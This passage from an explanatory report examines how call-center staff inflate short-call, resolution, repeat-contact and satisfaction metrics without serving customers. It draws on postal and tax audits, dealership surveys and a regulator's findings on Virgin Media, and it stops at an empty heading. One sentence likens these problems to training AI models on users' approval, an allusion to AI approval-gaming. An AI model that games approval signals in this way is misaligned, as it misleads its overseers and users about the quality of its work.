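In July 1999, 3.6 percent of calls ended within 3 seconds, against 0.2 or 0.3 percent in the months after the managers acted. More than nine in ten of these July calls were therefore above the normal number, and a manager who accused an agent of hanging up on one of them would usually have been right. At 10 seconds the excess was about three calls in four, and at 30 seconds it was fewer than half. A shorter limit leads to fewer false accusations but misses more hang-ups. The 3-second list would have contained only a little over half of the hang-ups on the 10-second list. Agents who know the limit can also wait a little longer before they hang up. The workers in Rome, who ended calls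 at two minutes and forty seconds, would not have appeared on any of these lists, although a chart of call lengths would have had a spike there.

Chance makes the list less reliable for detecting small amounts of cheating. Some ordinary calls are very short because lines drop and people dial the wrong number. Suppose that 2 percent last under 10 seconds, roughly the bank's rate after October. An honest agent with 800 calls a month will average about 16 of these, but about one honest agent in thirty will have 24 or more by chance.

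Suppose that 5 agents out of 100 each hang up on eight callers, which in the last section was enough to turn a narrow miss into a bonus. They will average 24 short calls each. If the manager investigates everyone with 24 or more, the list will contain two or three of these five and about three of the other 95, so more than half of those investigated will be innocent. The bank's worst agent, with several hundred short calls in a month, would have topped any such list from January on. The check easily finds agents who hang up on many callers, but it often misses those who do it only to reach a threshold.

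Honest agents also differ from each other more than chance would suggest. At the bank, one agent's share of short calls stayed between 1 and 3 percent every month of the year and hardly changed when the managers acted. That agent may have kept hanging up on customers, or the short calls may have had another cause, such as the kind of customer who called. Agents who specialized in internet support had under half a percent short calls. A manager who compares everyone with one center-wide figure will suspect some agents because of the calls they get. It is safer to compare agents with others who take the same kind of call, and with their own earlier months.

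Some phone systems log which side ended the call. This helps to clear agents whose customers hung up on them, but the log can mislead. An agent who solves the problem, says goodbye and hangs up first has done nothing wrong. The log may also show the customer ending a mobile call that dropped in a tunnel, or a call on which the agent left them on hold until they gave up. Hold time would count toward the agent's handle time, so leaving customers on hold suits an agent who wants to avoid work rather than one trying to meet a handle-time target.

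The usual check for transfers is to look for agents who transfer far more calls than their colleagues. This often flags new agents, who know less and may not have the authority to approve a refund. It also flags agents who get many misdirected calls and should be transferring them. A low transfer rate doesn't prove good service either, because an agent can achieve one by telling customers to ring back.

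Comparing agents with their colleagues also fails when everybody does the same thing. On the evening Lloyd describes, no agent would have stood out, because the whole team was sending callers away. A manager would have had to compare that evening with others, and might still have put the shorter calls down to a quiet shift.

All these lists are therefore better for choosing which recordings to hear than for deciding who is guilty. The center Woodcock studied recorded every call. *Working the Phones* (Woodcock, 2017) notes that managers could never have listened to them all, though supervisors on the floor could pick out particular ones. Twenty-four calls of under 10 seconds take less than four minutes to play, while a random sample of ten ordinary calls could take an hour and would probably contain none of the hang-ups.

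Some recordings will still not show what happened, because they hold only a greeting and then silence. The manager can then check whether the same customer called again within a few minutes, as people who have just lost a call usually do, unlike those who dialed a wrong number. This requires knowing who called, but the bank's system stored a customer's identity for only about 47 percent of calls, mostly because it kept none for people who reached an agent without waiting.

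## How are resolution and repeat-call figures improved without solving the problem?

A call center can only infer that a problem was solved from signs such as the agent's own report, the absence of another call, or a closed ticket (the record of a customer's problem, which is meant to stay open until staff have dealt with it). A center that measures resolution may therefore miss agents who hang up on callers or send them elsewhere, leaving the problem unsolved.

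| What the center counts | A problem counts as resolved when | How the figure can rise without a fix |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | the agent ticks "resolved" after the call | The agent ticks it anyway |
| Closed tickets | someone closes the ticket, often by a deadline | Staff close it before anyone confirms the fix |
| Survey answers | the customer says the call dealt with the problem | Callers with failed calls get no survey, or answer before they know |
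| No repeat contact | the customer does not call again within a set window | The customer waits or gives up, or the software misses the second call |

A false tick is hard to prove without listening to the call. Tickets leave a written history that auditors can read much later, so most of the evidence below concerns tickets.

### A hundred callers and a seven-day window

Suppose 100 people call a broadband company, which counts a problem as resolved if the customer does not call again within seven days. Agents solve 70 of the problems, and none of those customers calls back. Of the other 30, 24 call again within the week and 6 give up. The company counts those 6 as resolved and reports a resolution rate of 76 percent.

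Managers then add a bonus for the resolution rate. Agents start telling callers with difficult faults that an engineer is looking into it and that they should allow ten working days, although no engineer has been told. They say this to 18 callers, ten of whom have problems the agents would not have solved anyway. An agent could have solved the other eight callers' problems in another 15 minutes. The number of solved problems falls to 62.

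The 18 callers wait, as the agents told them to. Of the other 20 callers with unsolved problems, 16 ring again within the week, the same share as before, and 4 give up. Only 16 of the 100 callers have rung back in time to count, so the center reports a resolution rate of 84 percent, eight points higher than before, although agents solved eight fewer problems. When the 18 ring again in the third week, the software treats their calls as new contacts. If an agent then fixes the fault, the same problem counts as resolved twice.

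### Closing complaints to beat a deadline

The US Postal Service has a well-documented record of closing complaints early. In 2008 a contractor's agents answered its phone line, followed a script and sent each complaint to the customer's local post office, which had two business days to resolve it. The service's auditors examined the 2.3 million complaints from 2008 and found that staff had closed 96 percent of them on time (USPS Office of Inspector General, *Customer Complaints*, 2009).

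The auditors then read the case files for a statistical sample of 784 complaints about missing mail. They projected that staff had left 493,185 of 992,548 such complaints unresolved, or 50 percent, with a margin of about five points either way. Some staff had closed cases without returning calls that customers had asked for. Others had left a voicemail and not followed it up, or had written that they would investigate but had not. Post office employees and district officials told the auditors that staff did this to keep their cases off a report that listed overdue complaints.

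The 50 percent figure probably overstates the share of unsolved problems. The auditors counted a complaint as unresolved if the file showed no action to address it, but management said some staff had fixed problems without recording it, and the auditors accepted that this might be true in some cases. Management also disputed the motive, but the auditors based that finding on what the people who closed the cases told them. Those people were post office staff and district officials, so the audit is better evidence about anyone who has to close tickets by a deadline than about the agents who took the calls.

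The Postal Service agreed to check closed cases for quality but stopped enforcing the checks in 2010. *Customer Complaint Resolution Process* (USPS Office of Inspector General, 2012) examined 2,950,823 complaints from the year to March 2012 and found that 180,418, or 6.1 percent, came from customers complaining again after staff had closed their earlier case. It estimated that handling these repeats cost $8.8 million, or about $49 each.

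One customer's mail had stopped because the post office believed her home was vacant. She told a supervisor that it wasn't, and staff closed the case the next day with a note that the mail would stay on hold. She complained again that day, and a third time five days later. Staff then closed the second and third cases, also without solving the problem. The note on the second only restated her complaint.

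Staff who managed complaints blamed the repeats partly on the focus on closing cases on time and partly on customers or issues prone to them. The auditors favored quality checks and noted that the Great Lakes area, which had checked closed cases the longest, had one of the lowest repeat rates, at 5.2 percent. But the Southern area also ran checks and its rate was 6.8 percent, tied for the highest, while the Western area ran none and had the lowest rate, 5.0 percent, so the figures by area don't show that the checks worked.

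### Closing tickets without asking the user

A help desk can guard against early closure by requiring staff to ask the user whether the problem is fixed. The IRS, the American tax agency, has this rule at the help desk for its own employees. For *The End-User Incident Management Process Can Be Improved* (2022), auditors from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration read 30 closed tickets to check whether staff followed the rule, and found the user's agreement recorded in 14. They chose the tickets by judgment rather than at random, so the result can't be extended to all 94,549 tickets that staff closed that year.

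TIGTA's *Incident and Service Ticket Management Needs Improvement* (2026) examined 2,642 IRS tickets from the two most urgent categories, which cover outages that stop important work. Staff had closed 2,556 of them, or 97 percent, without recording the user's agreement. The IRS responded with training.

The missing agreements look more like neglect than gaming. Staff missed the time target on 47 percent of the same tickets, and on 86 percent of those in the top category. People who close tickets early to beat a deadline would not miss it so often. Some of these outages affected thousands of employees, so it may not have been clear whose agreement to get, and the IRS has promised to obtain it only "where applicable." A ticket closed without the user's agreement may well record a real repair, but a manager lacks the evidence to tell which of these tickets do.

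### A new record for an old problem

When a customer calls back about a fault already marked as fixed, the agent can reopen the old ticket or start a new one. Suppose a help desk closes 100 tickets in a month and 20 of the customers call back. If agents reopen the old tickets, the desk reports that 80 percent of its tickets stayed closed. If they open and close 20 new tickets instead, the desk has 120 closed tickets with none reopened, and reports 100 percent.

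Opening a new ticket also benefits the agent, because the old one may be weeks old and overdue, while the new one starts with a fresh deadline. This could happen at the Postal Service without anyone intending it, because a customer who complained again became another case. The auditors had to search the whole database to find the repeats.

Software can catch hidden repeat calls by counting any second contact from the same customer. But the second call may be about something new, so a center may count only second calls about the same matter. The count then depends on the reason agents record for each call, and an agent can hide a repeat call by recording a returning billing dispute as a general inquiry.

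Miscoding the second call mainly helps the agent who took the first one. In a large center the same agent rarely takes both, so an individual gains little from it unless the whole team shares a target. Miscoding the first call helps an agent more where the center excludes some call reasons from the resolution rate. Suppose an agent resolves 70 of 100 calls, and the center excludes calls about network outages. If the agent records 10 of the 30 failures as outages, the rate rises from 70 percent to 78 percent (70 of 90).

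Such codes can be poor even when no one is trying to game a target. IRS help desk staff had 185 codes for the cause of a problem, but TIGTA found that 83 percent of 96,116 tickets carried no code or one that explained nothing, most often "Not Listed." Managers blamed staff shortages and the extra demand during the pandemic. That is plausible, since a vague code is quick to choose, just as the one-line notes in Lloyd's broadband center were quick to write. The codes are not evidence that anyone recorded a false reason to improve a figure. But managers could not have used them to find repeat problems by cause, and an agent who falsified codes would have been hard to spot among so many useless ones.

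### Promising action and putting customers off

An agent can close a ticket by promising a fix, and the promise can delay the customer's next call until the repeat-call window has passed. A Postal Service customer reported that nobody was collecting mail from his box. The next day an employee closed the case, noting that they had left him a message promising to talk to the carrier. The customer complained again 13 days later, and staff closed that case too, noting that the regular carrier was off and that they would speak to him. The first case would have counted as a success under a seven-day repeat-call measure like Virgin Media's, which a later section covers.

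The Postal Service's own rules already prohibited entries such as "Will talk to carrier" as a record of action taken. The rule makes sense because a promise is sometimes a proper answer, and the promise alone doesn't show whether the agent has acted. A refund may take ten working days, and an agent who has requested it has done everything possible on the call. A manager can check whether the refund request exists, but this takes longer than reading the closing note.

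An agent can also discourage the customer from calling again, for example by saying that another call would put the request at the back of the queue or that nobody at the center can do anything more. If the customer believes this and doesn't call back, the repeat-contact measure counts the problem as solved. The closest example in the Postal Service files is staff who closed complaints after telling customers to call a different post office. This sent the next call to another office, though the auditors did not say that staff did it for that reason.

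Many claims that agents do these things on purpose come from the trade press. In Call Centre Helper's *The Real Reason Your Agents Are Cheating to Hit Targets*, the consultant James Lawther predicts that people under targets will "stop the clock," drop awkward cases as exceptions and inflate the number of completed tasks. If a help desk's clock stops while a ticket is waiting for the customer, for instance, an agent can pause it by asking an unnecessary question. Lawther gives no call-center data, and his main example is a cheating scandal in Atlanta's schools. The Postal Service audits support his prediction about inflated task counts. His account of stopped clocks and discarded exceptions is plausible but rests on his experience, as does any estimate of how often agents put customers off or falsify the reason for a call.

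### When the organization chooses the definition

Many of the Postal Service employees who closed unresolved complaints were following local instructions. Officials in 26 of the 80 districts had written their own versions of the national procedure. In San Francisco, staff could close a complaint within two business days by recording the customer's contact details and saving the file. Portland let staff close a complaint after two days and resolve it within 14. Mississippi told staff to close any complaint they could not resolve by the due date, note what they planned to do, and come back to the file later. A district's on-time figure would be the same whether staff closed unresolved complaints to hide them or because they were following local instructions.

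At the IRS, staff said managers had instructed them to close unresolved tickets before the agency shut down its old ticket system in 2023. Of 6,632 tickets closed there, TIGTA found that 1,251, or 19 percent, had not been resolved. The auditors could not tell whether staff had re-entered them in the new system. The closures were a shortcut in moving between systems, not a response to anyone's individual score, but they would still have made the old system's backlog look smaller.

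An organization can also define resolution so that it hardly depends on the customer. The IRS help desk measured "First Level Resolution" as the percentage of contacts that the desk itself closed, whether or not the user agreed that the problem was solved. In fiscal year 2021, it met its 60 percent target for this measure every month but missed its 85 percent satisfaction target every month. The low satisfaction may have had other causes, since callers also waited longer than the eight-minute target every month and the survey covered technicians outside the desk.

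The IRS long reported mainly a "Level of Service" for its public phone lines. *Improving IRS Telephone Service* (2024), by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, reports that this measure reached 87.6 percent on the main lines in the 2024 filing season, while live agents answered 32.1 percent of the calls received. The figures differ mainly because the measure leaves out people whose calls end before they join a queue for an agent. The IRS had no first-contact resolution rate at the time, and TIGTA (2025) reported that it was still developing one.

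The IRS has since planned a "Customer Response Rate," for introduction by October 1, 2026. It describes the formula in its replies to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*:

response rate = (calls and chats answered + paper cases closed) ÷ (calls and chats received + paper cases received)

The agency calls the result the percentage of inquiries "resolved." A taxpayer who calls three times about one missing refund and reaches an agent each time would count as three resolved inquiries, so calls that don't fix the problem could raise the rate as long as somebody answers the next one. The Advocate replied that the measure must also reflect whether the agency resolved the taxpayer's issue.

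The Postal Service counts a problem as a complaint only if the first contact does not resolve it, according to *Customer Complaints Process* (2021), a report by GAO, the congressional audit office. A problem that an agent wrongly treats as settled on the phone may therefore never enter the complaint figures.

### Is a caller who stays away satisfied?

Defenders of the repeat-contact measure usually argue that people with an unsolved problem call back, so most of those who don't must be satisfied. This is often true. Postal Service managers said that some complaints about missing mail concerned items that arrived late or had never been sent, and those customers might have had no reason to complain again.

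Two Postal Service audits suggest that many people don't come back even when nobody seems to have helped them. Half of the missing-mail complaints in 2008 had no recorded action, while only 6 percent of all complaints in 2011–12 were repeats. The figures come from different years and different sets of complaints, and some of the 2008 cases were solved without a note, so the gap doesn't show how many people gave up. Still, it makes a low repeat rate weak evidence that problems were solved.

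Some customers may also try again and fail to get through. The Taxpayer Advocate Service describes an IRS measure that counts a phone call or office visit as a success if the records show no other call or visit within 90 days. That window is far longer than software vendors recommend and would catch most of the promises described above. But taxpayers abandoned 38 percent of their calls to the IRS in fiscal year 2024. If the records leave out calls that never reached anyone, a taxpayer who called back five times and gave up would count as having needed only one call, as would one who wrote a letter instead.

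Survey results on resolution depend on whom the survey reaches and when. In a 2017 survey by the Taxpayer Advocate Service, 38 percent of taxpayers said they couldn't resolve their issue on the first call. In the IRS's own survey in fiscal year 2024, 86 percent of callers agreed that the call had addressed their need. Service may have improved in between, but the IRS survey starts as soon as the call ends, too early for callers to know whether the fix has worked. It had 4,721 respondents, a response rate of 1.9 percent, and it misses callers whose calls drop. The IRS says it can't reliably tell whether the taxpayer, the agent or a technical fault ended those calls.

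A center also overstates resolution if it asks callers only about the agent and reports the answer as resolution. Arizona's tax department asks about the agent and the outcome separately. In 2024, across 58,187 responses, callers rated the agents 4.5 out of 5 but rated whether the call had resolved their concerns 3.9. Callers to the Postal Service's line were similarly satisfied with its agents, but one in three was not satisfied with the overall experience, according to the USPS Office of Inspector General's *Improving the Customer Experience with USPS Customer Care Centers* (2018).

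A better test is to wait a few weeks and then ask a random sample of the customers who have not called back whether their problem was solved. The Postal Service had a similar rule, which required a follow-up survey for at least 25 resolved cases per clerk each month, two to four weeks after resolution. In 2012 the auditors spoke to officials from ten districts and found that four did these surveys. Officials said they relied instead on a general survey of randomly chosen postal customers, which did not single out people who had complained.

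Such a survey would have to be repeated, because silence becomes less informative once agents are rewarded for it. Of the 100 callers in the example, 76 stayed silent for a week before the bonus, and 6 of them (8 percent) still had their problem. After the bonus, 84 stayed silent and 22 of them (26 percent) still had it. A manager who found the measure accurate in the first month would have had good reason to trust it, but it would no longer have been accurate in the second.

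## How do agents raise satisfaction scores without giving better service?

Customers answer satisfaction surveys themselves, so an agent can't raise the score just by ticking a box. But few customers respond, and the agent is often the last person they talk to before responding. Agents can influence what customers answer, influence which customers respond, or leave a colleague with the bad score.

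Much of the evidence comes from car dealerships, where manufacturers survey buyers and reward dealers for high scores. Car salespeople meet customers in person, usually without being recorded. Call-center agents have only a few minutes with each customer, and a supervisor may hear the recording, so they probably beg openly for high scores less often.

### How few replies make a score

Some centers survey customers with a recorded voice as soon as the call ends, while others email them or call them back. *Post-Transaction Telephone Surveys*, a US government fact sheet, lists the agent who handled the call among those who can conduct the survey. When that agent does, dissatisfied customers have to make their complaints directly to the agent.

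In *Survey Accuracy and Insightfulness Considerations*, the survey company SQM Group puts the usual response rate at 3 to 10 percent. Centers that set a quota for each agent typically aim for five completed surveys a month, but SQM advises ten. At those response rates, a center has to invite between 100 and about 330 of an agent's callers to get ten replies.

If an agent gets only ten survey replies in a month, one angry customer can decide whether the agent meets the target. The effect of a bad rating depends on how the center calculates the score. Some centers count 4s and 5s out of 5 as satisfied, while others count only 5s, a measure called a top-box score.

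| Ten surveyed customers | Average | Share of 4s and 5s | Top-box share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine give a 5, one gives a 1 | 4.6 | 90% | 90% |
| Six give a 5, four give a 4 | 4.6 | 100% | 60% |
| Nine give a 5, the angry one never replies | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |

A top-box score is the percentage of ratings that are 5s, so an agent with six 5s and four 4s gets 60%, even though none of those customers was unhappy. An agent with nine 5s and a 1 from an enraged caller gets 90%. This gives agents a strong reason to tell customers that a 4 isn't good enough.

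Small samples also make the score depend heavily on luck. If the target is 85 percent satisfied and an agent gets ten replies a month, one who satisfies 85 percent of callers will miss the target in nearly half of all months, and one who satisfies only 75 percent will meet it in about one month in four. Better service therefore improves results slowly, while preventing a bad reply raises the score at once. An agent with eight satisfied customers out of ten misses the target at 80 percent, but if one of the two dissatisfied customers doesn't reply, the score is eight out of nine, or 89 percent.

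SQM recommends averaging over three months, which gives 30 replies at its preferred rate. The agent who satisfies 75 percent of callers would then reach the target only about one time in ten, and losing one bad reply would raise a score of 80 percent by 3 points instead of 9. SQM sells surveys, so it has an interest in larger samples, but the arithmetic supports its advice.

### Asking for a ten

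The trade calls a personal appeal for a high rating "survey begging." Fred Reichheld, who invented the widely used Net Promoter Score, is a critic of the practice. His score is based on asking customers how likely they are, from 0 to 10, to recommend the company to a friend. It is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 minus the percentage who answer 6 or less. If nine customers give a 10 and one gives a 6, the score is 90 − 10 = 80. A 6 from a customer who found the service acceptable lowers the agent's score as much as a 0 from a furious one.

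*Net Promoter 3.0*, a 2021 Harvard Business Review article by Reichheld and two co-authors, says inexperienced users abused the Net Promoter system by linking front-line employees' bonuses to the score. It describes employees telling customers they will lose their job without a 10, free oil changes offered in return for a 10, and companies never surveying customers whose claims they denied. It doesn't estimate how common these practices are.

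The website TrueDelta tried to count such practices among car dealers. For TrueDelta's *Automobile Dealer Sales Experience Survey Survey* (2007), it asked American and Canadian members of its car-reliability panel what the dealer had told them about the manufacturer's survey, and received 1,728 responses. Buyers could report more than one thing:

| What the salesperson or manager did | Share of buyers |
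|---|---|
| Asked to fix any problems instead of having them reported | 36% |
| Asked for perfect scores without begging | 28% |
| Said a bonus depended on perfect scores | 9% |
| Begged for perfect scores | 8% |
| Offered a gift for a perfect score or for help with filling in the survey | 2% |

The sample was not random, and only 7 percent of respondents were women. People with a bad experience are also more likely to answer such a poll, which would make the practices look more common than they were. Even so, few buyers reported the most extreme practices.

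Salespeople often tell customers that any rating below the maximum counts as a failure, which can be true. A dealer named Corder complained to WardsAuto that many manufacturers give dealers no credit unless the customer ticks "completely satisfied." *Designing Informative Rating Systems* (2018), a paper on an online labor market, suggests why the explanation works. It argues that people dislike giving a dishonest rating, but that a 5 for mediocre work doesn't feel dishonest once everyone understands 5 stars to mean average. An agent who tells a caller that a 4 is a failing grade changes what the caller thinks the numbers mean, so a 5 no longer feels dishonest. The paper proposes describing each rating in words, for example by reserving 5 stars for the best experience the customer has ever had.

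Agents can also appeal to pity. In Consumerist's *Car Dealerships Still Don’t Understand How Customer Surveys Should Work* (2015), a salesperson said that an 8 out of 10 for the dealership's snacks cost them $100 of a $150 commission. A customer who knows this may give a higher score to protect the salesperson's pay, whatever they thought of the snacks. But the appeal can backfire. One buyer in TrueDelta's poll didn't believe a salesman who said his job depended on perfect scores, and marked him down for lying.

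Some customers give top scores to avoid follow-up calls. In a 2020 Los Angeles Times report that described a Honda dealer in Tennessee, one person said nobody wants to give a 3 because of these calls. Companies make them to learn what went wrong, but customers also learn from them that an honest answer will take up more of their time.

In a call center, the obvious bribe is a credit on the bill. Taking $10 off because the service was down for two days is compensation, but offering the same $10 in return for a satisfaction score of 5 is a bribe, which the company pays for while the agent gets the bonus. A manager who sees only the credit on the account can't tell which it was without listening to the call.

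### Whether asking raises the score

Two studies suggest that asking for a high score makes customers less satisfied. Jones, Taylor and Reynolds (2014), in *The effect of requests for positive evaluations on customer satisfaction ratings*, had participants imagine a sale. Those who imagined a salesperson asking for a positive evaluation rated their satisfaction at 6.82 on a 9-point scale, compared with 7.23 for those who didn't, according to the newspaper Dawn (2014). The paper attributes this to reactance, people's tendency to resist when they feel pushed.

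*Dealers Lose When Influencing Satisfaction Surveys* (F&I and Showroom, 2004) describes a J.D. Power survey of 97,000 car buyers about their dealers' service departments. Six percent said the dealer had tried to influence their answers on a satisfaction survey. Their satisfaction averaged 795 points out of 1,000, which was 72 points below the average for other buyers. But among buyers who had received poor service, 12 percent reported such attempts. Dealers may have pressed the customers they expected to be unhappy, or unhappy customers may have remembered the pressure better, so the 72-point difference doesn't show that the pressure lowered satisfaction.

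In TrueDelta's poll, by contrast, 12 percent of buyers who had completed the manufacturer's survey said they gave higher scores because of what the dealer said, and only about 4 percent said they gave lower ones. TrueDelta thinks the true effect was larger, because people don't like to admit that someone influenced them.

These results can all be right. Participants who imagined a sale had no real salesperson whose bonus they could save, and J.D. Power's respondents were describing their satisfaction to a research firm. TrueDelta's buyers, however, were reporting the scores they gave on the survey that decided the dealer's bonus. A customer can resent being asked for a high score, think less of the company and still give a 10. If so, begging helps the agent but harms the company, which gets a high score and doesn't learn that the customer is annoyed.

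Even a neutral announcement of the survey can affect the answers. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Asking for Trouble* describes about 20 studies, one of them at a software-service center, in which people who expected to evaluate a product or service usually rated it lower. An agent who wants a good score therefore has some reason to mention the survey at the end of the call rather than the beginning.

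### Choosing who answers

Instead of pleading for high scores, an agent can keep unhappy customers from answering the survey, which is easy where the agent decides who gets it. Jay Minnucci, a call-center consultant, writes in Contact Center Pipeline's *Survey Erosion* that agents are unlikely to offer a survey when the call has gone badly. CXM's *Customers say you’re doing great*, another trade article, says they also leave out callers who are in a hurry. Neither article gives figures, but the motive is plain, and agents can skip the invitation without effort or lying.

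Agents can raise satisfaction scores by sending the survey only to callers who had a good experience, if the phone software lets them choose who gets it. *Avoid agent intervention in voice surveys*, by the survey company Medallia, lists several systems that can transfer callers to a survey automatically. On one system, NICE CXone, the agent has to transfer incoming callers by hand. Medallia tells clients to compare survey data with call performance to see whether agents are selecting callers this way.

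When surveys go out automatically, agents can't choose who is invited, but they can still influence who replies. Suppose an agent has 800 callers in a month, of whom 560 are satisfied and 240 are not, and 5 percent of each group reply. The center gets 28 good ratings and 12 bad ones, a score of 70 percent. The agent then starts saying how much a reply would help, but only at the end of pleasant calls. If the reply rate among satisfied callers rises to 15 percent, the center gets 84 good ratings and 12 bad ones, a score of 88 percent. The agent hasn't lied or asked anyone for a particular score, and every reply is sincere.

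A manager could notice this from the response rate, which rises from 5 to 12 percent in the example, so that rate is worth recording alongside the ratings, as in a field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba described in a later section. But managers would normally see a higher response rate as good news.

Pay schemes can leave employees better off when a customer ignores a survey than when the customer gives a fairly good rating. American Banker's *When Bankers Lobby Customers for Praise, Customer Service Loses* describes a salesperson telling the writer that an unanswered survey cost the staff nothing, while a score below 10 on any question cost them money. The writer was mostly happy with the service and ignored the survey, so the company never received a moderately good rating that included some criticism.

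A cruder method is to enter a wrong address or phone number so that the survey doesn't reach the customer. Corder, the dealer, told WardsAuto that staff at some dealerships put a false address on the paperwork of unhappy buyers, though he said his own stores did not. David Ensing of Maritz Research, which runs satisfaction surveys for car manufacturers, writes in *Let me help you with that* that false contact details are one of the most common forms of interference. Staff who enter their own details can answer the survey themselves.

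False contact details leave evidence because someone has to type them in. Ensing advises looking for duplicate addresses and phone numbers, and for dealerships where unusually many customers can't be reached. But a wrong number doesn't show why someone entered it, and a dismissal at an Irish car-hire company depended on that question.

In April 2009, a car rental company couldn't provide a car that a customer had booked because someone had put the wrong fuel in it. A colleague of the branch manager had entered the booking as a rental, so the company would ring the customer to ask about the service. The manager replaced the customer's phone number with the branch's own. A monthly report listed the change, and in December the company dismissed the manager for violating its ethics rules. He already had warnings about other matters.

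During the company's investigation he said he wanted to spare an irate customer another call. He later argued that only customers who had completed a rental were supposed to get one. Ireland's Employment Appeals Tribunal (2012) accepted his reason and found that he had nothing to gain from the change. That finding is hard to reconcile with his concession in evidence that survey feedback could affect his chances of promotion. The Tribunal also found the dismissal disproportionate and the company's procedures flawed, and awarded him €25,875, even though the company had a clear rule, a record of the change and an admission.

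### Leaving a colleague with the bad score

Agents can also transfer angry callers. If the center credits each survey to whoever was on the line when the call ended, the bad rating goes to a colleague. Suppose Ana and Ben would each get ten replies, eight good and two bad. Ana transfers her two angry callers to Ben, who can't calm them down either. Her score rises from 80 to 100 percent, with eight good replies out of eight, while Ben's falls to 67 percent, with eight out of twelve. The center's overall score is still 80 percent, so managers can't see the problem there.

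In practice the total may fall, because callers dislike transfers. SQM reports that agents transfer 19 percent of customers, and that satisfaction is up to 15 percent lower when they do. Some of that gap is probably due to agents transferring the hardest problems, rather than to the transfer itself.

It is unclear how often agents transfer callers to protect their satisfaction scores. Call logs record who transferred a call but not why, and a transfer also shortens the agent's handle time, which could be the motive instead. A center could look for agents whose transferred callers give much worse ratings than the callers they keep, but a good agent who transfers only the calls they can't solve would show the same pattern.

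If the survey counted for every agent who spoke to the customer, Ana would no longer gain, but Ben would have a reason to refuse difficult transfers, as the cancellations team in Lloyd's broadband center did to protect its own target. If it counted only for the agent who took the call first, Ben would have less reason to help.

### What the scores are worth

Ensing defines manipulation as getting customers to misrepresent their experience, or systematically preventing the survey from measuring it accurately. He includes encouraging only satisfied customers to respond, so the agent with 800 callers manipulated the survey without lying. His definition allows agents to show the survey to every customer, or to call and ask whether anything went wrong and then fix it, and doing so may improve the service.

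The request that TrueDelta's respondents reported most often, "if you can't give us a ten, call us first," is hard to judge. A customer whose problem gets fixed is better off than one who only reports it on a form, but the manufacturer doesn't learn that the problem happened and can't correct it at other dealerships. If the staff take the complaint and do nothing, the customer has also lost the chance to report it.

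Companies also have commercial reasons to ask for praise. *Mere Measurement Plus* reports a field experiment in which some customers' surveys began with a question about what had gone well. Over the next year, those customers spent 8.25 percent more than customers whose surveys left out the question. The averages were $143.16 and $132.25, according to the American Marketing Association's *Want to Increase Sales* (2017). The question asked for comments, not a score. Its effect on spending gives companies a reason to use it but doesn't show that the answers are accurate.

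Satisfaction scores can be informative even where staff press for high ones. In TrueDelta's poll, 20 percent of Hyundai buyers said the salesperson had begged for perfect scores, compared with 8 percent of all buyers. Yet 16 percent of Hyundai buyers who completed the manufacturer's survey gave below-average scores, compared with 5 percent overall. BMW's salespeople also pressed harder than average, and no BMW buyer in the poll gave an average or lower score. If pressure alone decided the ratings, both brands should have scored well. The groups were small (70 Hyundai buyers and 46 BMW buyers), but chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

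Satisfaction scores don't reliably show whether the agent solved the problem. SQM advises sending recorded or email surveys within an hour of the call, because customers remember the conversation less well after a day, but an hour is often too soon to know whether a repair will last. The IRS's survey of its callers has this problem too. A caller whom an agent has falsely promised a refund in ten days may give a 5 that evening. Training AI models on users' approval raises the same difficulty, which a later section covers.

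The ratings from Arizona's tax department in the last section fit this. SQM says long-serving agents often do worse on both resolution and satisfaction, which suggests the two are related, but it gives no numbers. A high score is therefore some evidence of good service but weak evidence that the caller's problem is solved.

*Learning from Service Experience Ratings* (2025), a study in the *Journal of Retailing*, reaches a similar conclusion about services in general. Ratings help a business monitor its employees' effort, but a business that relies on them too heavily can overlook the quality that matters most to customers in the long run. The paper distinguishes the quality customers experience from what economists call credence quality, which customers can't easily judge even afterwards. For example, a caller can tell whether the agent listened, but may never find out that a cheaper tariff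 was available.

Reichheld and his co-authors responded to the gaming by proposing a companion measure called earned growth, based on audited revenue from all customers. Employees can't raise it by pleading for a better score, but it doesn't help much in judging individual agents, because a customer's later spending also depends on prices, products and the other employees the customer dealt with. John Goodman, a customer-care consultant, argues in *NPS and customer experience* that earned growth doesn't solve some of the most severe practical problems with Net Promoter scores. He and Reichheld's team agree that companies shouldn't use those scores to evaluate individual service staff.

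## What did the Virgin Media commission scheme lead agents to do?

Companies rarely publish their pay rules for call-center agents, but Virgin Media, a British cable company with 5.8 million broadband and phone customers, had to give its rules to the regulator, Ofcom. On July 8, 2026, Ofcom fined the company £28 million for making it hard for customers to cancel by phone between January 2022 and September 2024. Ofcom's *Investigation into Virgin Media Limited’s conditions and procedures for contract termination* (2026), published on August 21, describes the pay rules and the checks on agents in detail.

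The agents' main target was to keep customers. Virgin Media also measured how many customers called again within seven days and cut the commission of agents with too many repeat calls. The company meant this as a safeguard, but it was too lenient to stop agents from keeping customers by obstructing them.

Virgin Media admitted breaking the rules and settled, which reduced its fine from £40 million. No court has therefore tested the findings, and a company that settles has little reason to dispute every estimate. The rule forbids procedures that discourage customers from changing provider. In 2020 a tribunal dismissed Virgin Media's appeal against an earlier decision under the same rule. It held that Ofcom must show a measurable effect on customers' behavior but need not show that a minimum number of customers were affected. Ofcom could therefore establish a breach without counting the calls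 that agents mishandled.

### Two conversations to cancel one contract

During this period, customers who wanted to move to a provider on another network had to contact Virgin Media first. Those who phoned chose option 4 on each of two recorded menus. Software then rated how likely each caller was to leave, and sent those it rated unlikely to a first tier of agents and the others to a second tier. First-tier agents could offer discounts but couldn't cancel a contract. If the customer still wanted to leave, the agent had to transfer the call to the second tier, where another agent made further offers before canceling.

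Two outsourcing firms employed nearly all of these agents, about 90 percent of them at one firm. A third firm scored their calls. Ofcom withheld the firms' names.

The agents handled 12.2 million calls in all. The 1.2 million calls that went from the first tier to the second appear in both columns of the table, and the figures for transfers to other departments are partly estimates.

| How the call ended | First tier (4.6 million calls) | Second tier (8.9 million calls) |
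|---|---|---|
| The customer agreed to a new contract | 23% | 29% |
| The agent transferred the caller to another department | 14% | 12% |
| The agent transferred the caller to the second tier | 27% | n/a |
| The agent canceled the contract | n/a | 14% |
| None of these | 36% | 45% |

The last row covers 5.6 million calls. Some of the callers wanted time to think about an offer, and others may never have meant to leave. Ofcom concluded that agents had obstructed many of the rest, but it couldn't give a number.

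### Five ways to avoid a cancellation

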